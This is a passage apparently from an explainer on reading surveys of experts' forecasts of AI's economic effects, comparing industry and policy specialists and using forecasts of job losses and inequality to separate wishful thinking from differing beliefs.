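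Comparing the 27 AI specialists from industry with the 25 from policy organisations would help rule out some of the other explanations. Both groups know a lot about AI, but the policy specialists presumably have less money at stake. If the industry specialists forecast more growth in the same scenario, a difference in knowledge would be a less likely reason. With such small groups, however, the analyst could detect only a large gap. If forecasts within each group had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.55 points, so even a one-point gap could be due to chance. A gap could also arise because people who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to join an AI company than a think tank.

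The study's forecasts of unwelcome effects could help more. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, due to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Most people would welcome faster growth and regret these other changes, so the analyst has forecasts of both welcome and unwelcome outcomes within one scenario.

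| | Growth | Jobs lost to AI | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry specialists think wishfully | Higher than economists' forecast | Lower | Lower |
| Industry specialists think AI has larger effects | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Some industry leaders' public statements fit the second row better. Amodei, who has suggested such high growth, has also said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Altman has predicted that whole classes of jobs will disappear. But both run companies whose products seem more impressive if they can replace workers, so their statements may be strategic forecasts. Some investors may also welcome job losses because replacing workers would cut costs. An analyst should therefore ask the 27 industry specialists whether they regard job losses as bad news before comparing their forecasts of those losses with the economists'.
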